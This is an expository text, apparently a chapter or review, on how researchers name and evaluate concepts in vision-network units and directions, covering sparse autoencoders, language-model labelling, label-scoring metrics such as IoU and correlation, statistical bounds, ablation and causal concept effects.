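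CRAFT, published by Fel and colleagues in 2023, finds directions by factorising a matrix A, in which each row holds the activations for one crop of a picture. It looks for two smaller matrices U and W, with no negative entries, whose product UW is close to A. The rows of W are the directions, and U gives the amount of each direction in each crop. For example, if a crop of a wheel has the activations (4, 0, 2), a crop of a road has (0, 3, 3) and a crop with both has (4, 3, 5), two directions can describe all three crops, because the third row is the sum of the first two. Unlike ACE, which puts each segment into one group, CRAFT can describe a crop as a mixture of directions. However, it can only use patterns that vary between crops, so if every crop showed a wheel on a road, it couldn't separate the two. CRAFT also doesn't label its directions, as Dreyer and colleagues note.

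Sparse autoencoders take this further by learning directions from a whole dataset instead of a single class. One motivation is the idea that a network may represent more concepts than it has units, which would explain why many units are polysemantic. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, trained sparse autoencoders with 8,192 directions on the vision parts of two multimodal models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3. Their autoencoders rewrite the activations z as

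z ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f₈₁₉₂d₈₁₉₂ + b,

where the d's are the learned directions, b is a constant vector and the f's state how active each direction is. For each position in a picture, the autoencoder keeps only the k highest f's and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the directions to make the sum as close as possible to z. Since only a few directions may be active at once, training favours directions that match patterns which recur in the data.

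Training a sparse autoencoder requires pictures but no labels, and Ferrando and colleagues used ImageNet. The choice of pictures can affect which directions the autoencoder learns, as well as what names they get. A pattern that rarely occurs in the training pictures may not get its own direction.

*Sparse CLIP* (2026) trains CLIP itself to have sparse features that respond to both pictures and text, so naming them doesn't require a separate model. Users can run a vocabulary of 98,619 words through the model and name each feature after the words that activate it most. For most features, these words fitted the pictures that activated the feature most. This method only works for models that also process text. The words and pictures can also agree because the model learned the same accidental association from both.

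### Asking a language model for the name

A sparse autoencoder can produce thousands of directions, too many for people to name by hand. Researchers now often show example pictures to a multimodal language model, which accepts both pictures and text, and ask it for a description. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, used general-purpose models to describe units without labelled training data or a fixed list of concepts. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes MAIA, a system in which a language model can also generate new pictures or edit existing ones before it gives a description.

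*Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a simpler pipeline, in which a model receives up to five of the examples that most activate a unit and completes the sentence "this neuron activates for ...". The instructions require a specific answer without hedging, so even a unit with no clear pattern will get a confident description. The pipeline then tests the description on other examples. Adding heatmaps that highlight the relevant regions typically raised the test score by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

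Such a model can choose the wrong feature when several occur together in the examples. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, give an example from a ResNet-18, although they used CLIP to choose the words. The pictures that most activated one unit suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". When they generated new pictures from each phrase, the unit's activation rate was 0.98 for the coat pictures and 0.26 for the beard pictures.

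Ferrando and colleagues studied this problem for directions that respond to backgrounds. They labelled each direction in two ways. In the first, they gave the language model the five pictures that activated the direction most. In the second, called steering, they gave it a blank white picture, added the direction to the activations of the vision part, and had the model describe the picture. For one direction, the five pictures led to a label about a bird on a branch among blossoms, while steering led to one about intertwining branches with dark berries. Combining the two methods gave "flowering tree branch". Only the branches appear in all three labels, so the berries, like the bird, may be accidental.

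They then inspected the 300 directions for which the two methods' scores differed most. In Gemma 3, 125 of these changed from a background label to an animal label when the language model saw pictures with heatmaps, but only 23 did when they hid everything outside the activated regions. Heatmaps may be better than unmarked pictures, as in the earlier pipeline, but they leave the animal visible, and the model may still describe it. The 300 directions were chosen because their scores differed most, so the error must be less common in general. The count also seems to treat the steering label as correct.

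Steering removes the need for probe pictures when naming a direction, but it makes the label depend even more on the language model. The 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 gave better labels for the same directions than the 4-billion-parameter version. On most of Ferrando and colleagues' scores, steering alone did worse than example pictures, and combining the two did best.

### Which examples to show

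In the workshop study *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) tested how the example pictures affect the label. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of existing vision models for three kinds of picture: computer-generated faces, microscope pictures of tumour tissue and satellite photographs. They gave a language model, usually GPT-4.1, pictures that did and did not activate a direction, and it labelled the difference. GPT-4.1 then used only this label to judge which of up to 200 new pictures activated the direction. The score is the F1 of these judgements, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and guessing gives about 50%.

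Going from 1 to 24 examples raised the score in all three collections, from 48.2% to 60.9% for faces, from 64.3% to 68.1% for tissue and from 63.4% to 69.7% for satellite pictures. Most of the gain came from the first eight examples. For faces, showing the examples in two grids, one with the concept and one without, scored 59.9%, while showing them as separate pictures scored 56.1%. For the other collections, separate pictures scored about 1.7 points higher than grids. Meissen and colleagues suggest that grids work well for faces because the faces are aligned, so a model can compare the same place in each picture.

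The most activating pictures were a poor choice for the two real collections. For tissue, they gave 63.6%, compared with 69.9% for pictures drawn at random from the top 60% of the activation range. One direction for pale staining responded most strongly to empty slides, which are pale but show no stained tissue. For faces, the best results came from the top 20%, perhaps because computer-generated pictures contain fewer such outliers.

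Meissen and colleagues also tried to produce pairs of pictures that differ only in the concept. They shifted a picture's activations z along the concept's direction v to z + v(t − v·z)/|v|², which makes the direction's response exactly t. An image generator then turned the shifted activations back into a picture. A high and a low value of t give a counterfactual pair, such as the same face with and without glasses. As an alternative to generating a picture, they searched for the real picture whose activations were closest to the shifted ones.

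| Comparison pictures | Faces, GPT-4.1 | Faces, Qwen3-VL | Tissue, GPT-4.1 | Satellite, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 52.9% | 67.8% | 67.3% |
| Random | 65.9% | 66.9% | 68.4% | 69.6% |
| Closest real pictures | 59.7% | 59.0% | 63.4% | 61.8% |
| Generated counterfactuals | 67.2% | 64.7% | 60.5% | 65.2% |

Counterfactuals worked best only for faces, and only when GPT-4.1 wrote the labels. With Qwen3-VL, a smaller open model, random pictures worked better. For tissue and satellite pictures, counterfactuals were worse than no comparison. Meissen and colleagues argue that one can remove glasses from a face, but that it is unclear what a picture of open water should become without the water. The poor results for the closest real pictures suggest that photographs that differ in only one concept are rare.

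Small differences in these results are uncertain. Meissen and colleagues state that a difference of 0.6 points is significant on the faces, but their calculation assumes five runs per method. For single runs with the same spread, the threshold would be about 1.3 points, which is counterfactuals' lead over random pictures with GPT-4.1. The calculation also accounts only for the random choice of test pictures, not for the choice of examples.

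For 281 of the 512 face directions, neither random pictures nor counterfactuals produced a label that scored above 75%. Some of these directions may have no short name, or the language model may have failed to find one.

Meissen and colleagues also tested the pipeline on directions for 14 known face attributes. With random comparison pictures, the generated labels scored 85.2% on average, close to the 88.2% for the true names. Yet the direction for "red lipstick" was labelled "Dark/Black Lipstick", and the one for "dark hair" was labelled as visible natural hair without a head covering. Meissen and colleagues explain that a wrong label can score well if its concept often appears together with the true one. If a direction detects its true concept with an F1 of φ, and a share c of the pictures with either concept also shows the other, the wrong label scores about c × φ. With φ = 0.95 and c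 = 0.9, the score is about 86%, slightly above the generated labels' average.

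## How a label is tested against activations

Suppose a unit fires on 50 of the 50,000 pictures in a probe dataset, and all 50 show poodles. The dataset has no other poodles, but it has 500 pictures of dogs (including the poodles) and 2,000 of animals (including the dogs). The labels "poodle", "dog" and "animal" all have 100% precision, because every picture on which the unit fires shows a poodle. IoU is highest for "poodle", at 50/50 = 1, compared with 50/500 = 0.1 for "dog" and 50/2,000 = 0.025 for "animal".

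When researchers show people a unit's most activating pictures and ask whether a label fits, they measure precision, which can be high even if the label is too broad. Raters would be right to approve "animal" for the poodle unit, for example. Recall doesn't reveal when a label is too narrow. If another unit fires on all 500 dogs and someone labels it "poodle", the label's recall is 100% because the unit fires on every poodle.

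The table compares these cases on several common measures. In the AUC, pairs of pictures with equal activation count half.

| Measure | Poodle unit, "poodle" | Poodle unit, "dog" | Poodle unit, "animal" | Dog unit, "poodle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Recall | 100% | 10% | 2.5% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 100% | 99.1% | 96.1% | 99.1% |
| AUC | 1 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.995 |
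| Pearson correlation | 1 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.10 |

Accuracy is high for every label because almost all the pictures show no animal and do not activate the unit. The AUC is lower for the labels that are too broad but barely drops for the one that is too narrow. Only the last three measures are clearly lower for every wrong label.

### NeuronEval and its two checks

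Oikarinen and colleagues put 19 existing evaluation methods into one form, which they call NeuronEval. Every method computes a score from two lists, a and c, with one entry per picture or per pixel. The list a holds the unit's activations, and the list c shows whether the concept is present, or the probability that it is. Methods can differ in the scoring function, the source of c, whether entries stand for pictures or pixels, and the choice of pictures. Network Dissection, for example, takes c from human outlines, uses one entry per pixel and computes IoU. Other methods get c from paid raters, a model such as CLIP or an image generator.

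To compare the functions, Oikarinen and colleagues took units whose best concept they knew and damaged the list c in two ways:

- Missing labels: each picture of the concept loses its label with a probability of one half. This imitates a label that is too narrow, such as "poodle" for the dog unit.
- Extra labels: random pictures without the concept receive the label, until about twice as many pictures have it. This imitates a label that is too broad.

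The score should drop both times. Each metric was scaled to run from 0 to 1, and any fall of more than 0.001 counted as a drop. The tests covered real units from vision and language models and simulated units that match their concept exactly. A metric passed if its score dropped in more than 90% of cases in every test.

Of the 18 metrics, only Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, IoU and F1 passed. Cosine similarity is the same as correlation except that it doesn't first subtract the averages. AUPRC treats the label as a prediction of when the unit fires and measures the area under the resulting precision-recall curve. These are some of the results for real units:

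| Metric | Score drops when labels are removed | Score drops when labels are added |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Correlation, top and random pictures only | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |

(Oikarinen and colleagues use the names "precision" and "recall" the other way round, and they call this AUC "inverse AUC".)

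Precision is the share of the pictures activating the unit that have the label, so adding the label to more pictures can raise precision but can't lower it. Recall is the share of the pictures with the label that activate the unit. A random half of the labelled pictures has the same recall on average, so removing the label from the other half raises recall about as often as it lowers it.

Most of the other failures occur because concepts are rare. Suppose a unit matches its concept perfectly, and let γ be the share of pictures that show the concept. Removing half the labels creates errors on γ/2 of the pictures, so accuracy falls from 1 to 1 − γ/2. If the concept appears in one picture out of 1,000, accuracy falls by 0.0005, which is too small to count. The AUC falls by even less, about γ/4. IoU falls from 1 to 0.5 in both checks, however rare the concept is.

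The same problem affects a popular way to save on labelling, which is to compute the correlation from a sample where half the pictures are the unit's most activating ones and half are random. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 of each. If one picture in 1,000 is falsely labelled, the 25 random pictures will include such a picture only about 2.5% of the time, so the false labels usually don't change the score.

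The errors in real labels are not random, but this seems to matter little. Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the random changes with real subclasses and superclasses from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy, and the five metrics passed again.

They also tested the metrics on units with known concepts, mostly the output units of classifiers. A good metric should score each unit's correct label above all the wrong ones. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation, correlation averaged 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, IoU and F1 0.81, and precision only 0.67. IoU and F1 always rank labels in the same order, because F1 = 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU), so their scores are equal. Both need a threshold to split activations into "fires" and "doesn't fire", which discards information and may explain why correlation did better. However, output units are trained to detect a class,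 so the metrics could rank differently on hidden units.

Cosine similarity has a flaw that neither check reveals. Oikarinen and colleagues report that adding 1 to every activation of the concept units in a bird classifier lowered cosine similarity's score in this test from 0.90 to 0.04, while the scores of all the other metrics stayed the same. The next layer could cancel such a constant, so it carries no information about what a unit detects, and correlation is therefore the safer choice.

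Oikarinen and colleagues present the two checks as a minimum requirement. A metric passes if its score falls when a label gets worse. Passing doesn't establish which scores are good enough. IoU passes, but an IoU of 0.04 is still very weak evidence that a unit detects its concept.

### Pictures generated from the label

Correlation and IoU require an entry in c for every picture, which is difficult when a label can be any phrase. CoSy, the method of Kopf and colleagues, avoids this by generating pictures of the concept. An image generator, usually Stable Diffusion XL, receives the label as part of its prompt and produces a set of pictures. The network then processes these and a control set of real photographs, such as ImageNet's validation pictures. CoSy averages the unit's activation map on each picture and computes two scores:

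- the AUC, here the probability that a random generated picture activates the unit more than a random control picture
- the mean activation difference (MAD), which is the average activation on the generated pictures minus the average on the control pictures, divided by the standard deviation on the control pictures.

Kopf and colleagues first tried this on output units, whose correct labels are the class names. For a ResNet18, the correct names had an average AUC of 0.98 and a MAD of 6.46. Randomly chosen class names had an AUC of 0.47 and a MAD of −0.11, about as expected for unrelated labels. In four networks, generated pictures of a class activated its unit slightly more than real photographs did, but the two ranges of activation overlapped widely.

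In a comparison of existing labelling methods, the quality of the labels varied substantially, and labels for lower layers were generally less accurate than those for higher layers. The choice of score can affect how the methods rank. INVERT, one of these methods, picks the concept or combination of concepts for which the unit has the highest AUC on labelled photographs, so a test based on AUC will tend to favour it.

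More generally, both of CoSy's scores fail the check with missing labels. If a unit responds to all cats, generated pictures of black cats will activate it just as well, so "black cat" will score about as high as "cat". Oikarinen and colleagues explain that a better metric is hard to use here because CoSy counts every control photograph as lacking the concept, though some show it. These mistakes barely affect the AUC but would badly distort IoU. They suggest measuring recall with generated pictures and precision with human raters, then combining the two into F1. Another option is to have a model check all the pictures for the concept, including the control photographs.

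An image generator also adds associations to a concept. Given the prompt "lamp", it may mostly produce white lampshades in cosy living rooms. The unit from earlier sections that responds to pale ellipses would then get a high score for "lamp", and a unit that responds to sofas might too. Kopf and colleagues' test on output units wouldn't reveal this, because it compares the right name with random names, and a random class rarely appears in the same surroundings as the right one. A harder test would compare "lamp" with "sofa" and "oval". Kopf and colleagues also found that prompts asking for a close-up work well for objects, while a general phrase such as "photo of" is better for scenes. A close-up would leave out most of the living room but still show the lampshade's shape.

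### Asking people about more than the top pictures

People can judge real photographs, but a dataset has too many to show them all. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that having three raters check a whole dataset for one label of one unit would cost about $600. That paper is an early version of *Beyond Top Activations*, which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. Both versions estimate the correlation from a small sample of pictures.

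A uniform random sample doesn't work for rare concepts. If one picture in 1,000 shows the concept, a sample of 180 has an 84% chance of containing none, in which case the correlation can't be estimated. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore use importance sampling. They first use SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to estimate how likely each picture is to show the concept. The probability q of choosing a picture is then roughly proportional to |ā × ĉ|, where ā is the unit's activation and ĉ is SigLIP's estimate, each measured in standard deviations from its average. This favours pictures that are unusual in both respects, but every picture has some chance of selection.

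To correct for the uneven sampling, they multiply each picture's contribution by p/q, where p is the picture's probability under uniform sampling and q is its probability under the sampling they used. If a picture is 50 times as likely to be sampled as it would be under uniform sampling, its contribution is multiplied by 1/50. The sample of top and random pictures lacks this correction, so its correlation fails the check with extra labels.

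Importance sampling needed about a thirtieth as many pictures as uniform sampling to reach the same error. The benefit depends on how well SigLIP detects the concept. In a simulation with 180 pictures per unit, for concepts that SigLIP detects almost perfectly, the average error was 9% of the true correlation with importance sampling and 68% with uniform sampling. For concepts that it barely detects, the error was 27% with both methods.

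Raters also make mistakes. In a trial with clear concepts such as "lizard", they gave the wrong answer 13% of the time. If 10 of 10,000 pictures show a concept, a single rater with this error rate would mark about 1,300 others by mistake. To reduce these errors, Oikarinen and colleagues use Bayes' rule to compute how likely a picture is to show the concept, given the ratings and a prior probability. If two of three raters say yes, the odds are multiplied by 0.87/0.13 = 6.7. With a prior of 5%, the probability rises to 26% if two raters say yes and to 94% if all three do. A majority vote would count the picture as a definite yes in both cases.

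SigLIP can also supply the prior, with a separate value for each picture. The same two votes out of three then give a probability of 98% if the prior was 90%, but less than 1% if the prior was 0.1%. According to the 2025 version, Bayes' rule reduces the number of ratings needed to about a fifth. Together, the two techniques lower the estimated cost of the whole study from $108,000 to $720.

The CVPR version used three raters and 180 pictures per label, and cost about $2.20 per label. It covered 100 units from a late layer of a ResNet-50 and 100 from a transformer, ViT-B/16. The table shows the average correlation between the units' activations and the labels from five methods. Describe-and-Dissect is Bai and colleagues' language-model method, and Linear Explanations is Oikarinen and Weng's method, restricted here to one concept per unit.

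| Network and prior | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect | MAIA | Linear Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, same prior for all pictures | 0.102 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.088 | 0.126 |
| ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | 0.136 | 0.147 | 0.118 | 0.099 | 0.180 |
| ViT-B/16, same prior for all pictures | 0.093 | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.056 | 0.102 |
| ViT-B/16, SigLIP prior | 0.157 | 0.117 | 0.090 | 0.126 | 0.245 |

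Linear Explanations came first in every row, ahead of the newer methods that use language models to write descriptions. But the version tested also used SigLIP to choose its labels, so a test that relies on SigLIP may favour it. Its lead over CLIP-Dissect is statistically significant in both networks with the SigLIP prior, but in neither when all pictures have the same prior (p = 0.06 and 0.43). Its lead over INVERT, Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA is significant with either prior.

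The lack of statistical significance could also be due to noise. By the study's estimate, about 800 human ratings per label are needed to match the accuracy of SigLIP alone, and it collected 540. That estimate comes from ImageNet classes that raters and SigLIP can both recognise, so SigLIP may be less accurate on the odder labels given to hidden units. We can reasonably conclude that Linear Explanations did better than three of the other methods, but its advantage over CLIP-Dissect is uncertain.

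The low correlations matter more than the ranking. At a correlation of 0.18, a label accounts for about 3% of the variation in a unit's activation, and at 0.245 for about 6%. Rating errors lower these figures somewhat, and some units in a random sample probably have no good short label, but the best available one-phrase label still leaves most of the variation in a typical unit's activation unexplained. Weighted sums of several concepts did better in an automated test, with average correlations of 0.38 and 0.35 for the two networks.

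### What a statistical guarantee covers

A label's score on one set of pictures is only an estimate, and choosing the highest-scoring of many labels makes that estimate too optimistic. Yan and colleagues compare this to overfitting in machine learning. Labelling searches for a concept that fits a given unit, much as training searches for a network that fits given labels, and the best score found in either search is partly due to chance.

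They prove a bound on this error under two assumptions. The list of candidate concepts must be finite, and the probe pictures must be independent random draws from the population of pictures that the claim is about. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the estimated score of every concept on the list is then within r of its true score in that population. For accuracy,

r = √(ln(2|C|/δ)/(2n)),

where |C| is the number of concepts and n the number of pictures. The formula for IoU is the same, except that n counts only the pictures on which the unit fires or the concept is present. It follows that the true score of the chosen concept is at most 2r below that of the best concept on the list.

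With 10,000 pictures, 1,198 concepts and a confidence level of 95%, r is 0.023 for accuracy. If the unit fires or the concept is present in 550 of the pictures, r for IoU is 0.099, more than twice the threshold of 0.04. Reducing r for IoU to 0.02 would take about 245,000 pictures. For the AUC of a concept that appears in only 10 of the 10,000 pictures, this worst-case bound is useless, at 0.73.

Accuracy also had the smallest errors of all the metrics in Yan and colleagues' simulations, but this is no reason to prefer it. Accuracy is easy to estimate for rare concepts largely because it hardly depends on them, and it fails NeuronEval's checks for the same reason.

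Some methods in use don't meet these assumptions. A language model that writes a description after looking at the pictures doesn't choose from a fixed list. Network Dissection has a fixed list, but its IoU counts pixels, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent. Testing a label on new pictures removes the need for a fixed list, because the label is chosen before the test and |C| is 1. In the example, this lowers r for IoU from 0.099 to 0.058.

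Yan and colleagues also use their resampled datasets to give each unit a set of possible labels. They label the unit on 100 such datasets, then add labels to the set, starting with the most frequent, until it covers at least 95 runs. To guarantee that the set contains the right concept, they assume that this concept is on the list and that its true score exceeds every other concept's by at least a margin Δ. If the set covers k of K runs, their lower bound on the probability that it contains the right concept is the probability that at most K − k − 1 runs go wrong, when each goes wrong with a probability p that depends on Δ. For 95 of 100 runs, the bound is 99.7% if p is 1%, but only 44% if p is 5%.

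Nobody knows Δ in practice, and the number of pictures needed depends heavily on it. With 1,198 concepts and IoU as the score, getting p down to 1% takes about 2,500 pictures if Δ is 0.1 and about 62,000 if Δ is 0.02, counting only pictures on which the unit fires or the concept is present.

The proof also assumes that the runs are independent and that each is as reliable as a run on newly collected pictures. But the 100 datasets are all resampled from the same probe pictures, so if those pictures are unrepresentative, the runs can all give wrong results at once. The proof would therefore support the guarantee for 100 freshly collected datasets, but not for resampled ones.

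The procedure is still a way to find unstable labels with little extra computing time. For CLIP-Dissect on a ConvNeXt, 100 runs took about 30% longer than one. In the ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect's most common label for a unit came up in 67% of runs on average, less often than Network Dissection's. A label can keep changing as more pictures are used. CLIP-Dissect labelled one unit "python" with 100 pictures, "sculpture" with 1,000, "reptiles" with 10,000 and "python" again with 50,000.

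Even when the assumptions hold, a label is "right" only in the sense that no other concept on the list has a higher score in the population the pictures came from. In the earlier chest X-ray example, if the list contains "cloudy lung" but no word for the hospital's markings, "cloudy lung" could have the highest true score, and the guarantee would still apply to it.

### What no score of this kind can measure

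All these scores are computed from a unit's activations and the presence of a concept in a set of pictures. Depending on the metric, a high score supports an association claim or a detection claim for pictures of that kind. The layers after the unit play no part in the calculation, so deleting them or setting all the unit's output weights to zero would leave every score unchanged. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore limit NeuronEval to descriptions of what activates a unit. They consider descriptions of how a unit affects the network's output equally important, but testing those requires changing the unit's activation and measuring what happens to the output.

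## Whether the network uses what the label names

Someone testing whether a network uses a concept can easily confuse three possible facts: that a linear classifier can read the concept from the activations, that a tiny step along the concept's direction changes the output, and that adding or removing the concept in the picture changes the decision.

Linear probes, Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect test only whether activations correlate with a concept. TCAV measures how a very small step along the concept's direction in activation space affects the class score. To find out whether the concept itself changes the decision, researchers have to change it in the image and run the network again. Switching off a unit shows that the output depends on that unit, but not which concept the unit responds to.

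Suppose a unit's activation a is 8 on pictures with a lamp and 0 on the others, and a network answers "bedroom" if its score for that class is above 2. Three networks could compute the score from this unit in different ways:

| Score for "bedroom" | Can a probe read off the lamp? | Does a tiny step change the score? | Does removing the lamp change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, whatever a is | yes | no | no |
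| 5 + 0.01a | yes | yes | no |
| a, up to a maximum of 3 | yes | no | yes |

For pictures of bedrooms with lamps, the second network has a TCAV score of 1, although lamps never affect its decision. The third has a TCAV score of 0, although removing the lamp lowers its class score from 3 to 0. A linear probe would succeed equally well on all three networks.

### Switching units off

Morcos and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, switched off units in trained networks and measured how much accuracy fell. They compared each unit's drop in accuracy with its class selectivity, the measure on which the butterfly unit scored 0.92. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the rank correlation between selectivity and importance was −0.43, so more selective units tended to affect accuracy less. Most of this correlation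 came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review that covers the experiment, adds that most neurons had little effect on accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. They found that removing a single unit tends to significantly reduce accuracy for a few classes, and that the unit's selectivity predicts this reduction reasonably well. If removing a unit lowers the accuracy for one of 365 equally common classes from 60% to 20%, overall accuracy falls by only 40/365, or 0.11 percentage points.

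In 2020, Bau and colleagues measured how much their VGG-16 scene classifier relied on each of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer. For each class, they switched off the units one at a time and ranked them by how much balanced accuracy fell on training pictures. Balanced accuracy gives pictures of the class the same total weight as all other pictures combined, so guessing scores 50%. They then removed groups of units and tested the network on new pictures. For "ski resort", the most important units included detectors for expected features such as snow.

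| Units switched off | Balanced accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Twenty of the 512 units are therefore nearly sufficient for recognising ski resorts, and without them the network does little better than chance at that task. Accuracy on some other classes must also have fallen, because overall accuracy dropped by 0.7 points. Ski resorts are one class in 365, so complete failure on them would account for at most 0.27 points.

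These measurements hardly conflict with those of Morcos and colleagues, because a unit can be vital to one class and nearly irrelevant to overall accuracy. Class selectivity is also different from having a good concept label. A snow unit responds to ski resorts, glaciers and igloos, so its selectivity for any one class may be low even if it detects snow perfectly. Consistent with this, Bau and colleagues found that the units that best matched concepts were those that mattered to many classes. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, cite another study in which removing units selective for edge orientation did more damage than removing less selective ones. The real disagreement is about whether single units are worth studying, which depends on what one wants to know.

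Removing one unit at a time can also miss units that the network uses. Suppose a network has two identical lamp units and its score for "bedroom" depends on the larger of their activations. Switching off either one leaves the score unchanged, and lamps stop affecting it only when both are off. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that removing several units together suggested that selectivity is mildly beneficial, which removing single units had not shown.

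Leavitt and Morcos object instead that switching off units in a trained network can't show whether the network needed to develop selective units. They trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity and found that networks don't need to learn it and that it sometimes impairs performance. This is a good reason not to treat selective units as essential to image recognition. It matters less to someone auditing a particular network, who wants to know what that network relies on, even if another network could do without it.

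The ski-resort experiment doesn't establish that the network uses what the units' labels name. Bau and colleagues chose the units because removing them harmed classification, and then looked at their labels. If a "snow" unit also responds to white walls, removing it could harm the classification of ski resorts because the network loses information about snow or about white walls. One would have to check whether the harm is confined to pictures with snow, and whether removing the snow from those pictures has the same effect as removing the unit.

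This is easier to test in an image generator, because one can look for the concept directly in the pictures it produces. In the same study, Bau and colleagues used a segmentation model to match the units of a generator of church scenes to objects. When they switched off 20 units matched to trees, more than half of the tree pixels disappeared, and the generator filled the gaps with plausible buildings or background. This is strong evidence that the generator uses those units to draw trees. When they switched on units matched to doors, doors tended to appear on buildings but not in the sky, which shows that a unit's effect depends on the activity of other units.

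### Changing the concept in the picture

Goyal and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect*, define the effect of a concept as the average change in the output when someone adds the concept to a picture and leaves everything else alone:

effect = E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)].

Here f(x) is the network's output for a picture x, E is the average over pictures, and do(C = 1) means someone has set the concept to "present" rather than selected pictures in which it was already present.

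When a concept tends to appear with a class, comparing pictures with and without the concept can give a different result from adding the concept to a picture. Suppose half of a set of pictures show bedrooms, and a network gives "bedroom" a probability of 0.9 for bedrooms and 0.1 for other rooms, whether or not they contain lamps. Lamps appear in 80% of the bedrooms and 20% of the other rooms. The average output is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 for pictures with lamps and 0.26 for pictures without. These averages differ by 0.48, but adding a lamp to any of the pictures would not change the output, so the causal concept effect is 0.

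Estimating the effect on ordinary photographs requires an image generator that can change one concept at a time. Goyal and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, networks that compress a picture into a short code and reconstruct it, with the concept as an extra input. They could then generate two versions of a picture that were meant to differ only in the concept.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the generator. If most photographs with lamps show warm, dim rooms, a generator may darken the room when it adds a lamp, and the estimate will include the effect of the darkness. A generator that blurs its pictures can also make a network respond less than it would to real photographs. Generating useful pairs can be hard. In experiments by Meissen and colleagues, generated pairs helped with aligned faces but not with tissue or satellite pictures.

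Even with a perfect generator, an average can hide opposite effects. If adding a lamp raises the score for half of the pictures and lowers it by the same amount for the other half, the causal concept effect is 0 although every output changed. It therefore helps to look at the individual changes too.

The effect also doesn't show which unit or direction is responsible, because it is measured only from pictures and outputs. To test whether the network uses a "lamp" unit, one could remove the lamp from the picture but hold the unit at its old activation. The lamp's effect ran through that unit if the score then stays where it was, and through other parts of the network if the score falls as far as before.

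The effect can be measured only when someone can edit the concept, so it is perhaps most useful for checking easier methods. CEBaB (2022) tested TCAV and other methods for language models against the measured effects of human edits to restaurant reviews.

### Separating a concept from its companions

When nobody can edit the pictures, the alternative is to correct for correlated concepts statistically. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, do this by dividing the variance of a layer's activations among all the concepts at once. Their method needs a few hundred pictures or brain scans with labels for every concept and for the outcome the network predicts. It has four steps:

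1. Find a weighted sum of the activations and a weighted sum of the concepts and the outcome that vary together as much as possible. This technique is called partial least squares.
2. Subtract what these sums explain, and repeat on the remainder until a new pair accounts for less than 1% of the total squared covariance.
3. Within each pair, order the concepts by their squared weights. The first gets credit for all the variance in the activations that it explains, the second only for what it adds, and so on.
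4. Add up each concept's credit and express it as a share of the layer's total variance. Whatever remains is reported as unexplained.

Suppose a network's output depends on a patient's sex, which explains 64% of the output's variance. Income has no effect of its own but has a 0.5 correlation with sex. Tested alone, income explains 0.5² × 64%, or 16%, of the variance, so it looks moderately important. In ICON, sex has the larger weight and comes first, so it gets the full 64%, income gets nothing, and 36% remains unexplained.

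The order in step 3 is a convention, as Rane and colleagues acknowledge, and it can make an explanation look simpler than the network is. Suppose an output is the sum of two concepts that contribute equally and have a correlation of 0.9. Either one alone explains 95% of the output's variance, so the one with the slightly larger weight is credited with 95% and the other with 5%. A short list of important concepts is therefore not evidence that the network uses only those.

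The first test of ICON used computer-generated pictures, for which it was known which concepts affected the activations. Of 100 concepts, only 15 influenced the pictures. The error, measured across 90 trained networks, was half the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true shares, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. In the two layers before the output, ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22, while the best of seven other methods had 0.52 and 0.39. At the output, a standard regression measure was slightly better than ICON, with an error of 0.14 against 0.15. When irrelevant concepts had a correlation of 0.6 with relevant ones, a linear probe gave these irrelevant concepts 8 to 12 times as much importance as uncorrelated concepts, while ICON gave them at most 1.2 times as much.

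Rane and colleagues point out that the comparison favours ICON because the "true" importance was itself a share of variance, which probes and CAVs don't estimate. A concept's share of variance in a hidden layer also doesn't measure whether the network uses the concept, since later layers may not use that part of the activations. Rane and colleagues therefore recommend following a concept through the layers to see whether it still has a large share of the variance at the output.

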